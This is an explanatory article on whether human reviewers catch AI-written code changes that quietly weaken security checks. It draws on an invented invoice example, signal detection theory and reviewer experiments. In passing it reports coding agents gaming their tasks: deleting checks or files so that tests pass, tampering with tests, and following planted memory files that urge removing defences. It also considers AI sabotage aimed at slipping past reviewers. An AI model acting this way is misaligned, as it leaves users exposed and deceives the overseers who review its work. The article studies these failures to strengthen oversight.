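# Whether human code reviewers can catch weakened safeguards in plausible AI-written changes

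## What it means to weaken a safeguard in a code change

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. Teams rely on it to find defects and to prevent any one person from altering the product unobserved. Until recently the author was nearly always a colleague, but a good part of the code under review now comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and can submit the result themselves. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws its data from a collection of 932,791 changes that such agents proposed on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

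Some of the code changes that reach a reviewer remove protection. A change might delete a few lines that block certain requests, or stop a test from running, with a plausible reason in the accompanying text. How often reviewers catch such changes is an empirical question, but the answer depends a good deal on how one defines "weakening" and "catching".

### From proposal to merge

An author, human or AI, edits a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the shared version, with a title and a description. GitHub's documentation page *Pull requests* describes several tabs for the reviewer, including ones for the description and discussion, the results of automatic checks, and the diff. Reviewers read the diff line by line. It marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and shows a few unchanged lines around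 them for context. Reviewers don't see other unchanged code unless they open it. They also see the rationale, meaning any text that supports the change, which includes the description, the messages attached to commits (saved steps in the edit history), comments in the code, and replies to questions.

Meanwhile, continuous integration (CI), a set of automatic builds and tests, runs on each new version of the proposal. GitHub's *About status checks* explains that a project can require some of these checks to pass before anyone can merge. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions a human reviewer can make: comment, approve or request changes. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* gives two common conditions for merging, an approving review from at least one other collaborator and a pass on every required check. Under that arrangement, one approval is enough to merge a change that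 has passed the required checks.

### A tidy-up that removes an ownership check

Take an invented web application that stores customers' invoices. A pull request arrives with the title "Remove duplicate ownership logic". Its description reads: "The invoice page already confirms the owner before it calls this function, so the second check is redundant. No change in behaviour." The diff is short:

```diff
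 def download_invoice(user, invoice_id):
     invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
-    if invoice.owner_id != user.id:
-        raise PermissionDenied()
     return invoice.as_pdf()
```

Before the change, the function returned an invoice only if the person requesting it was its owner. Afterwards, it returns the file to anyone who requests it. This matters if any route to the function lacks an ownership check elsewhere, which a reviewer cannot tell from the diff alone.

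Suppose the invoice page does check ownership, as the author wrote, but the company later added a phone app that calls `download_invoice` directly after confirming only that the caller has logged in. The description then holds only for the web page, and any customer can use the app to read other people's invoices by trying different invoice numbers. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this flaw as missing authorization, meaning that the product doesn't check whether someone trying to reach a resource is allowed to. If the app goes through the checked page instead, the tidy-up is harmless, even though the diff is identical.

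Developers usually promise that a tidy-up makes "no change in behaviour". *RefactorAssist* (2026), a paper on AI-written restructuring, defines refactoring as restructuring code to improve its quality while preserving its external functionality. If a change deletes the check that a user owns an invoice, the functionality stays the same for the owner. It differs only for requests that the old code would have refused, which hardly anyone makes in ordinary use.

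CI may not show whether a safeguard was weakened either. The project might have a test that checks that a stranger who requests an invoice is refused, but if the stranger in the test is not logged in, the login check refuses the request and the test passes with or without the ownership check. *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on security flaws, documents a similar case in which an unrelated check produced the expected error code. In another case, an agent restricted file requests to the permitted folder but did not restrict who could make them. Two checks on the same execution path can look like duplicates but guard against different things. *SecProbe* therefore argues for evaluating the complete execution path, including checks in dependencies that the change did not modify.

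Reviewers often lack that wider view. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, interviewed ten developers and surveyed 182 practitioners. One survey respondent wrote that reviews "show only a limited view of an application". Seven of the ten interviewees assumed that some other component or team was responsible for security. A reviewer who assumes this will find the invoice description easy to accept, since it names the other component.

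### The forms a weakening can take

A safeguard is code, configuration or a test meant to prevent or reveal harmful behaviour. A safeguard weakening is a change that makes a safeguard block or reveal less than before, whatever the author intended. Identifying one requires comparing the protection in force before and after the change, because the number of deleted lines doesn't show whether protection was lost. Five forms are common, and any of them could occur in the invoice application.

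| Form | A version in the invoice application |
|---|---|
| Check removed | The comparison of owner and user disappears |
| Check made narrower | The comparison runs only for invoices from the current year |
| Permission widened | Support staff, who could read invoice totals, gain access to every file |
| Secure default switched off | New invoice files go into storage unencrypted unless someone asks for encryption |
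| Test or scanner silenced | The test with the stranger carries a marker that tells CI to skip it |

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had language models revise small programs over ten rounds. They describe three cases in which a model weakened security without being asked to and automatic security scanners did not flag the change. When asked to "simplify the code", a model deleted a function that validated user input. A request to improve performance led to an empty exception handler that silently discarded errors, and a request for an administrator shortcut led to a path around the permission checks.

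The first of these cases is ambiguous because the program still passed user input to its database through parameterized queries, which keep input from acting as a command. Chen and colleagues count the deletion as a degradation because input no longer went through separate validation. On a stricter reading, it would count only if the deleted function had rejected something harmful that the remaining code lets through.

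Configuration files allow a more mechanical test. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a study of AI repairs to such files, counts a security regression when a scanner rule passes before an edit and fails after it. This definition still requires a decision about partial losses. If two storage areas are encrypted and one loses its encryption, that is a regression under the study's standard count but not under its strict count, which requires the rule to fail everywhere. The standard count is the relevant one for a reviewer, since an attacker needs only the unprotected area. Neither count covers protections the scanner has no rule for.

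Changing one word can also weaken a safeguard. *Exploring Security Commits in Python* (2023) gives the example of a security fix that replaces `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load`, a safer way to read a data file. The reverse edit would undo the protection, but it would look like a change of style to a reader who did not know the two functions.

Unlike the other forms, silencing a test lets nothing through by itself, but it removes a warning that a later change would have triggered. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, has separate categories for deleting or relaxing an assertion (the line in a test that states the expected result) in the test files that grade the agent's work, weakening an existing test file outside that set, and adding a skip marker to an existing test. Reviewers can find it hard to tell a silenced test from a passing one. According to GitHub, a skipped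 CI job shows the status "Success" and does not block the merge, even if the project requires that job.

### New flaws and justified removals

Insecure new code can create the same vulnerability without weakening an existing safeguard. Suppose an agent adds a function `download_receipt` without an ownership check. Any customer can now read other people's receipts, but no protection existed before, and the diff shows only added lines. To catch the problem, a reviewer has to realize that a check is missing. In the invoice change, the diff shows the deleted line next to a reason for removing it. A reviewer could well be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other, so an experiment on new code gives only indirect evidence about deletions.

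Research on "security regressions" covers cases on both sides of this line. In *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) use the term for any vulnerability that a change introduces into a system previously free of it. This definition includes both the invoice case and a bug fix that adds a new memory error but leaves every existing check unchanged.

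A justified removal looks alarming in the diff but removes no protection. If every caller of `download_invoice` actually confirms the owner, the deletion is reasonable maintenance, because two copies of one rule tend to diverge. *Exploring Security Commits in Python* includes a real commit of this kind, which removes an unnecessary check on the length of a password salt (random data that a system mixes into a password before storing it). The paper classes the commit as unrelated to security. A reviewer who objected to every deleted check would catch all the harmful removals but also wrongly flag every justified one.

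Some checks are redundant on purpose. A team may check that a user owns an invoice both on the page and in the function, so that a mistake in one place does no harm. Deleting the function's check lets no new requests through today, but a later mistake on the page will expose the invoices. Whether the deletion weakens the safeguard depends on whether the safeguard is one check or both. If the team intended two layers, "both" is the better answer, but the diff rarely shows that intent.

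### Three origins of the same diff

The two minus signs in the invoice change could have come about in quite different ways.

The author, whether a developer or an agent, may have seen the check on the invoice page, overlooked the phone app and written the description in good faith. Ordinary maintenance produces such accidents. Braz and colleagues traced 78 vulnerabilities at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to 72 bug fixes. Developers had discussed the possible effect on security in only 5 of the 72 bug reports. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) includes a manual check of 23 commits, most of them large, that had introduced vulnerabilities into the Linux operating system. Most had been reviewed and were not badly written, and one introduced its vulnerability by renaming a variable during a refactoring.

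The deletion may also be a shortcut. An agent asked to make the phone app's download button work might see the app's test fail with "permission denied" and remove the check so that the test passes. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested a comparable situation. Agents reviewed pull requests with planted rule violations and were told to fix any they found. In 44 of 125 runs, the largest model, working without outside feedback, eliminated the violation by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added. These deletions removed a new feature, so the result shows the mechanism but not the loss of a safeguard. Wynter's company also sells the checker that the study tests as a remedy.

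A code change can also weaken the tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found tampering with tests in 3.69% of one model's training attempts. Those attempts succeeded less often than the model's average, 47% against 60%, so the shortcut did not help in that setting. Because the 3.69% figure comes from training attempts rather than pull requests in a working project, it is a poor guide to how many such edits reach a reviewer.

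The third possibility is deliberate harm by a person, or by an AI system following someone's instructions or pursuing its own goals. The person responsible may not be the one who submits the change. For example, *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) examines malicious project files that tell coding agents that removing defensive checks is an engineering convention.

In all three cases the reviewer reads the same diff and can read the same description, but the cases are not interchangeable as evidence. Honest mistakes aren't chosen to escape notice, and an honest author who is asked about the phone app will probably check it. Shortcuts tend to appear where something blocks the task, which gives a reviewer some idea of where to look, though an agent asked to justify one may just write a more persuasive explanation. A saboteur can choose the function, the timing and the wording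 to suit a particular reviewer. A hit rate (the share of weakened changes that reviewers flag) measured on honest mistakes therefore probably overstates how well the same reviewers would do against a skilled saboteur. It is harder to guess what that rate implies for shortcuts.

The definition of weakening leaves out intent partly because counting changes by their stated purpose would miss the invoice change. Siddiq and colleagues found security-related pull requests by searching titles and descriptions for words such as "vulnerability", "authorization" and "password", then checking the matches by hand. That method suits a study of agents doing security work, but it would not find the invoice change, whose description contains none of the words on their list.

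### What counts as catching it

Catching a weakened safeguard takes three steps, and a reviewer can stop after any of them. First, the reviewer notices that the ownership check is gone and decides to look into it. Second, the reviewer works out the consequence, here by finding the phone app's code and seeing that one customer could now read another's invoices. A reviewer who accepts the author's account instead of searching (automation bias, if the author is an AI system) has noticed the deletion but not understood its consequence. Third, the reviewer blocks or corrects the change, so that the check stays or an equivalent one is added to the app's path before the merge.

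A study that reports a single detection figure may be measuring any of these steps. A reviewer who asks "do we still need this check?", receives a confident reply and approves the change has passed the first step and failed the third. If a reviewer rejects the pull request over its naming style, the invoices are safe only by luck, and the next version may contain the same deletion. On GitHub, a "comment" review leaves general feedback without approving or requesting changes, so another reviewer can still approve the change and the weakened safeguard can be merged.

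Even a reviewer who understands the flaw may have to argue that it exists. One practitioner surveyed by Braz and Bacchelli wrote that colleagues without the necessary knowledge can be hard to convince that their code has a vulnerability unless someone demonstrates it. The flaw in the invoice change would be easy to demonstrate with two test accounts and one invoice number, but the reviewer would have to stop reading the diff and run the program.

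## Why a weakened safeguard should be hard to see

A reviewer who has doubts about the deleted ownership check must decide whether to spend an hour setting up test accounts to investigate. Many deleted checks are harmless, and the description already gives the reviewer a reason to move on. Psychologists have long studied people in similar positions, such as baggage screeners, radiologists and pilots. Their findings are good reason to expect reviewers to miss weakened safeguards, but not enough to predict how many.

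### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes how people sort uncertain evidence into two groups, here changes that weaken a safeguard and harmless changes. It compares the hit rate, the share of weakening changes that a reviewer flags, with the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless changes that the reviewer flags. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI systems and must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

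Suppose every change arouses some amount of suspicion. Harmless changes vary around a low average and weakened ones around a higher average, in two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of suspicion above which the reviewer objects. Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

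c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approval.

A hypothetical reviewer who flags 50% of changes that weaken a safeguard and 5% of harmless changes has a sensitivity (d') of about 1.64 and a criterion (c) of about 0.82. If 1% of changes weaken a safeguard, then among 10,000 changes the reviewer correctly flags 50 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the reviewer's 545 flags therefore concern a real weakening.

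The same reviewer could become more or less willing to object without getting any better at telling the two kinds of change apart. The numbers in this table are also invented, and d' stays at 1.64 throughout.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Objections that concern a real weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to object | 79% | 21% | 4 in 100 |
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 9 in 100 |
| Slow to object | 25% | 1% | 20 in 100 |

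The two curves are a simplification. Suppose half of a company's reviewers know about the phone app and always object to the invoice change, while the other half don't and always approve. The hit rate is again 50%, but no reviewer is weighing a faint suspicion against a threshold. Telling the second half about the app would solve the problem, whereas telling them to be more suspicious would mostly produce false alarms.

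### Rarity and the price of an objection

If the hypothetical reviewer approved every change, 100 of the 10,000 decisions would be wrong. Reviewing the changes leads to 50 misses and 495 false alarms, for a total of 545 wrong decisions. Reviewing is therefore worthwhile only if merging one weakened safeguard does more harm than about ten needless objections.

Signal detection theory has a general rule for this trade-off. A reviewer should object when the evidence is more likely to come from a weakened change than from a harmless one by at least this factor:

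(share harmless ÷ share weakened) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

When 1% of changes weaken a safeguard and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the factor is 99. At a sensitivity of 1.64, a reviewer who followed the rule would catch only about 2% of those changes. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor falls to 1, and the best policy is the one in the "quick to object" row of the table. For the company, leaked invoices could easily be that much worse than a needless objection. But the reviewer faces the delay and argument from a needless objection at once, while the harm from a miss comes later and often falls on someone else. A reviewer who responds to these personal consequences will approve more changes than the company would want.

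Visual search experiments show that people miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original result, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%.

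Researchers disagree somewhat about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* attributes the extra misses mainly to a shift in criterion, with only a very small change in sensitivity. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, rare targets led to more misses but no fewer false alarms. A shift in criterion alone would also have reduced false alarms, though they were already infrequent in that study and may have had little room to fall. If reviewers miss weakenings because their criterion has shifted, a reminder that weakenings occur could help them catch more, but could also cause more false alarms. The reminder would help less if reviewers have lost sensitivity.

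Frequent false alarms also damage the credibility of whoever raises them. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley describe "disuse", the neglect of a useful system, and name false alarms as a common cause. The people who set an alarm's threshold often fail to consider how rare the event is. A colleague whose objections are wrong 91 times in 100 could well be ignored too, and code authors would learn to argue the objections away.

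### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse", which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, connect reliance to trust, which they define as an attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely, and it becomes overtrust when it exceeds what the system can do. Trust can also be too general. A reviewer who has seen a coding agent produce tidy, working code may also trust its judgement about permissions, which is a different ability.

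Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight short trials on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

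Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports these rates as 41% and 3%. These were errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation did not prompt them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%. These were errors of commission, in which people follow the automation's recommendation without checking other evidence or despite contrary evidence. The commission figure has no comparison group because the other students had no aid to follow.

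Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. A team that judged the aid by this average would keep it, even though it made people much worse at handling the events it missed.

A second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, tested possible remedies. Neither a second crew member nor an instruction to verify every directive reduced commission or omission errors. Teaching people about automation bias lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

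Skitka also asked whether people overlook the contrary evidence or see it and discount it. Participants read three scenarios, about a plane, a car and a nuclear plant, which presented the computer's output and the gauge readings side by side and stated how reliable each was. They showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed bad instructions because they had not checked the gauges. Aviation Today describes a similar gap between what pilots said and what they did. Virtually all of them shut down an engine in a simulator after a false fire message, but they later said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

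### From gauges to code

A gauge in the student simulator stayed in the red for ten seconds and then reset itself, but a diff stays on the screen until the reviewer closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar distinction between vigilance experiments, which use fleeting signals, and medical screening, in which experts can study an image until they choose to move on. A brief lapse of attention should therefore matter less in code review than in the simulator. Reviewers also don't have to hold a joystick steady while they work, as the students did.

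Automation bias does not seem to require divided attention, though. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a review that found it in single-task medical work such as interpreting heart traces. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested final-year medical students on simulated prescribing software, a task closer to code review. The students missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts. Interruptions and greater task complexity had no effect on these mistakes. Like the cockpit aid, the software was also useful, since correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

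The larger difference is how much effort checking takes. A student could verify an instruction by glancing at a gauge known to be accurate. A reviewer of the invoice change has to find every piece of code that calls `download_invoice` and work out who can reach it. Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake as automation bias only if the person could have recognized the contrary evidence with suitable expertise and reasonable effort. A reviewer who never finds the phone app because another team keeps its code elsewhere has made an error, but it is not automation bias by that definition. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue that the label "over-reliance" encourages remedies, such as training, that do not address every cause.

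The cockpit aid also had a narrower job than a coding agent, which writes the change and often its justification. CI is more like the aid. If no test covers a logged-in stranger, CI reports no failure, and a reviewer who takes this as evidence of safety makes an error of omission. A reviewer who accepts the claim "No change in behaviour" without checking it makes something like an error of commission.

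Commission errors in the simulator are a weaker match for code review, because following the aid there meant taking an action. In Skitka's car and nuclear scenarios, participants tended to side with whichever source recommended action, whether that was the computer or the gauges. Some of the simulator's commission errors may reflect this preference for action. In code review, approval lets the work continue, while acting on a worry means objecting, so the same preference might even help reviewers catch problems.

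Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that AI-written code removes a check that programmers take for granted. People who try to change unfamiliar code by hand generally get stuck unless they understand it. A reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has passed CI without understanding it, and nothing in the process reveals this. Spinellis does not test the argument with an experiment. Reviewers could always approve a colleague's code without understanding it, but the colleague had to understand something to write it, whereas an AI-written change may be approved without anyone having understood it.

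### Noticing what is no longer there

People can notice an absence only if they expect something to be there. A reviewer can spot a spelling mistake in an error message by reading it, but will notice a missing rule about who may download an invoice only if they already think the function should have one.

The diff shows that a check was deleted, but the reviewer still has to find out whether anything else does the same job. To confirm the description of the invoice change, the reviewer only has to open the invoice page and see the ownership check there, whereas refuting it requires finding a caller that the description does not mention. Seeing the check on the invoice page feels like verification, even though the reviewer has not looked at the phone app. To be sure that no unprotected caller exists, the reviewer has to look everywhere one could be.

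Running the program does not help much unless the reviewer already knows what to try, because ordinary use rarely includes the requests that a safeguard refuses. Even a reviewer who tries such a request can miss the problem. For example, if a change narrows an access check so that it covers only recent invoices, a reviewer who tries to open someone else's recent invoice will still be refused.

Reviewers may also overlook a missing check because more obvious problems take up their attention. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite a finding that reviewers with AI assistance reported more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They suggest that the assistance draws attention towards easier problems. The serious defects may instead have been too hard for either the reviewers or the tool to find.

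### Two ways a rationale can work

A rationale might lower sensitivity by drawing the reviewer's attention to the wrong place. The invoice description mentions the web page, so the reviewer checks the web page and never thinks of other callers. A rationale might instead shift the criterion, so that the reviewer sees the deletion and has some doubt but accepts "redundant" as a good enough reason.

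Suppose a persuasive description reduces the hypothetical reviewer's hit rate from 50% to 30%. If the false alarm rate stays at 5%, sensitivity has fallen from 1.64 to about 1.12. If it drops to about 1.5%, sensitivity is unchanged and the reviewer has become more lenient towards every change. Because the hit rate is the same either way, an experiment that shows reviewers only weakened changes cannot distinguish the two cases.

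Harmless changes in the experiment also need descriptions as persuasive as those for changes that weaken a safeguard. If only the weakening changes come with good excuses, a reviewer may see every deletion but accept the excuses, while still objecting to 5% of the harmless changes. The calculated d' would then fall even though the reviewer had missed nothing. Asking reviewers what they noticed, as well as what they decided, would help to distinguish missing a deletion from accepting the excuse for it.

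Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar distinction within automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting available evidence against it. In the strong form, they consider that evidence and follow the system anyway. Skitka's scenarios suggest that the weak form better explains the simulator errors, but there is some evidence for the strong form too. In one experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), they abandoned a correct initial judgement for wrong advice. The experiment did not control for the experts' confidence, so some may have deferred sensibly on a question they found hard.

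An explanation can also increase trust even when its content should reduce it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. An explanation of why the aid might err still raised their trust in it. A candid remark in a pull request, such as "this may look risky, but the page already handles it", could plausibly have the same effect.

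Rationales can also help. An honest one, such as "this removes the only check for callers outside the web page", shows the reviewer exactly where to look. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports mixed evidence from clinical decisions. Explanations can give a false impression of rigour and make people less vigilant, but clinicians who disagreed with a model spent longer thinking when they had an explanation. Theory alone does not show which effect is larger for code.

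### Counting the weakenings that get through

Even a good hit rate protects only the changes that somebody reads. A simple formula combines the two:

M = V × w × (1 − r × h)

M is the expected number of changes that weaken a safeguard and that reviewers miss. V is the number of changes submitted, w is the share that weaken a safeguard, r is the share that a person really reads, and h is the chance that a reviewer who reads a weakening change blocks it. The formula assumes that unread changes merge.

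In an invented example of 1,000 changes, w = 1%, r = 0.8 and h = 0.5. Ten of the changes contain a weakened safeguard. Reviewers read eight of those ten and block four. The other four merge with a reviewer's approval and two merge unread, so M is 6. Of these values, experiments on reviewers can estimate only h.

Because h counts only the weakened changes a reviewer blocks, it can be lower than a hit rate that counts every question or comment. A reviewer who flags half of the weakened changes but withdraws a fifth of those objections after a confident reply has an h of 0.4, which raises M to 6.8.

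The value of r also has to hold for the weakened changes specifically. If reviewers skim changes titled as tidy-ups, and weakened changes often have such titles, they may read 80% of all changes but only half of the weakened ones. With h still at 0.5, M rises to 7.5.

False alarms are not in the formula, but they also take up reviewers' time. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reviewers in the first example would raise about 40 needless objections to the 792 harmless changes they read, alongside the four correct ones. If a manager asked them to read all 1,000 changes instead of 800, and reading faster lowered h from 0.5 to 0.4, M would still be 6.

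## How often reviewers notice missing checks in ordinary code

In the formula for missed weakenings, h is the chance that a reviewer who reads a weakened change blocks it. The closest evidence for its value comes from experiments in which developers reviewed code containing security flaws known to the researchers. The main experiments date from 2013 to 2022 and did not involve AI-written code. Their age matters less than it would for a study of AI systems because they measure what people notice, though reviewing habits may have changed.

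### Reviewers who knew they were looking for flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security problems in a small web application that had seven known vulnerabilities of three types. SQL injection lets a visitor's input act as a command to the database. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser, and cross-site request forgery lets a hostile website send requests in a logged-in visitor's name. All three types occur when a program fails to check or clean something it receives.

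None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers probably differed partly in how readily they reported a problem (their criterion, in signal detection terms).

These developers knew they were doing a security review, but someone reviewing an ordinary pull request usually isn't told to look for security problems. Two later experiments, both led from the University of Zurich, tested reviewers in that position.

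### A number that nobody checked

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) studied missing input validation, a safeguard that checks whether data from outside is acceptable before the program uses it. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom reported at least three years of professional experience, and told them only that the study aimed to improve code review. Each person reviewed one change of about 140 lines to a system that manages employees' vacations.

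The change came in two versions. The one shown to 80 reviewers placed an employee ID directly into a database query, a classic example of SQL injection. The one shown to the other 66 accepted a whole number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. For example, a request for minus five days of leave might add five days to the balance. Validating the input would fix either flaw, and reviewers could find either one from the change alone.

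In one group, 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of the 66 in the other group (21%) found the missing range check. Braz and colleagues conclude that developers were seven times more likely to detect the injection, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning hits divided by misses (52/28 and 14/52). The percentage who found the injection was about three times as high.

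The change also contained an ordinary bug that made the program misbehave in an unusual case, and 37 of the same 66 reviewers (56%) found it. Carelessness alone therefore does not explain why reviewers missed the range check. People can evidently read code closely enough to spot such a bug without asking what a dishonest user could do.

After the review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and asked them to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 then found it, bringing the total to 65 out of 80 (81%). Of the 52 who had missed the range check, only 7 then found it, bringing the total to 21 out of 66 (32%). The paper's text gives 18% and 40% for the range check before and after the warning, but these figures do not match its counts.

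This second review had no control group, so some of the 20 people might have found the flaw on a second reading without the warning. A few said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but had not been confident it was a problem, so the warning made them more willing to report it rather than helping them notice it.

### The effect of asking for attention to security

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave the instruction before the review and assigned it at random. Their 150 participants, 106 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a 160-line change that registered users for a web service. The change had two flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the failed query, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can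 break quickly.

One group of reviewers received no instruction about security. The researchers told the others that they were interested in security issues and gave them a definition of a vulnerability. Some of these reviewers also received either a general checklist with 22 questions or a short one with seven questions that all applied to this change.

| Condition | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated algorithm |
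|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction only | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-question checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.

The paper's counts imply that 8 of the 33 uninstructed reviewers (24%) found at least one flaw, compared with 84 of the 117 instructed reviewers (72%), so the probability of detection tripled. The abstract says the instruction increased that probability eight times, which is impossible because eight times 24% is more than 100%. It was the odds that rose about eightfold, from 8:25 to 84:33.

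Tripling the detection rate is still a large effect for a brief instruction. Detection of the password in the log rose even more, from 3% to 46%, but the 3% was a single reviewer, who worked at a bank whose staff receive warning emails about sensitive information in logs.

A separate team, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, had already found a similar effect in *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (2021). They asked freelance developers to review code that stored passwords insecurely, and prompted half of them to think about security. The prompt significantly increased their awareness of security. The study also asked the freelancers whether they would approve the code, which the Zurich experiments did not measure. Almost half wanted to release the insecure code, although they said they felt responsible for security.

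Nobody seems to have repeated either Zurich experiment with the same materials, so the freelancer study comes closest to an independent confirmation, but it used different code and a different measure.

### Looking, knowing and imagining an attack

The instruction in *Less is More* did not teach reviewers about logs or MD5. If it tripled the share who found a flaw, most of the additional reviewers must already have known enough to recognize one but would not have looked for it unprompted. Braz and Bacchelli found a similar pattern in their survey of 182 practitioners. When asked what issues they focus on in code review, only nine mentioned security. Once the subject was raised, 111 said they always consider it.

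Many reviewers still missed the flaws after the researchers told them to look, and the proportion who missed them varied greatly by flaw.

| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Additional share found with a prompt | Missed even with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Missing range check (2021) | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Password in the log (2022) | 3% | 43% | 54% |
| Outdated algorithm (2022) | 21% | 41% | 38% |

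The 2021 rows show results for the same people before and after the warning. The 2022 rows compare the uninstructed group with all 117 instructed reviewers, including those with checklists.

Prompting reviewers raised detection of each of the 2022 flaws by more than 40 percentage points, which fits the idea that reviewers mainly need a reason to look. The result for the missing range check doesn't fit that idea. Two thirds of reviewers failed to find the flaw even though they knew for certain that the change contained a vulnerability, which no company could tell its staff about a real pull request.

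The study's design may partly explain this. The warning came after a full review and a questionnaire, when reviewers may have been tired. Anyone who thought they had already found the vulnerability could also skip the second look, and eight reviewers said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

Reviewers' explanations for missing a flaw also differed by flaw. Among those who had the instruction but no checklist and missed the outdated algorithm, the most common reason was a lack of knowledge or experience. Those who missed the password in the log more often said they had overlooked it. For the range check, ten mentioned a lack of attention, nine a focus on other aspects of the code, and six a lack of knowledge or experience. These explanations may not be fully reliable, because reviewers gave them after the researchers had shown them the flaw.

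A reviewer has to know that MD5 is unsafe to catch its use, but almost every programmer already knows that a number can be negative. To find the missing range check, a reviewer had to imagine a user entering a negative number and work out what that user would gain. Braz and colleagues explain the gap between their two flaws in much the same way. SQL injection attacks are familiar from textbooks, but reviewers had to devise the attack on the range check themselves.

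Reviewers who are told to consider security still have to think of that attack, or the one on the invoice change, themselves. They may also assume that other code handles a problem. One instructed reviewer in *Less is More* accepted MD5 for this reason: "I was expecting that this could be configured in another part of the software."

Seeing an example of a flaw that reviewers don't normally look for can help them find another. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers reviewed code, and some of them could see a comment from another reviewer. For some, the comment pointed out that a function did not check for a null (absent) input, which can crash a program. These developers were more likely to find a second missing null check in the same change. Comments about a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for did not help them find another. Seeing a comment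 did not make developers more likely to miss other kinds of bugs.

### Why the checklists may have added so little

Given that result, it is somewhat surprising that the checklists in *Less is More* had no significant effect. To make reviewers use the checklists, the researchers required them to answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" to each question, and the software warned them about any they had left unanswered. The researchers also wrote the short checklist knowing which flaws the change contained, an advantage no team has with a real pull request.

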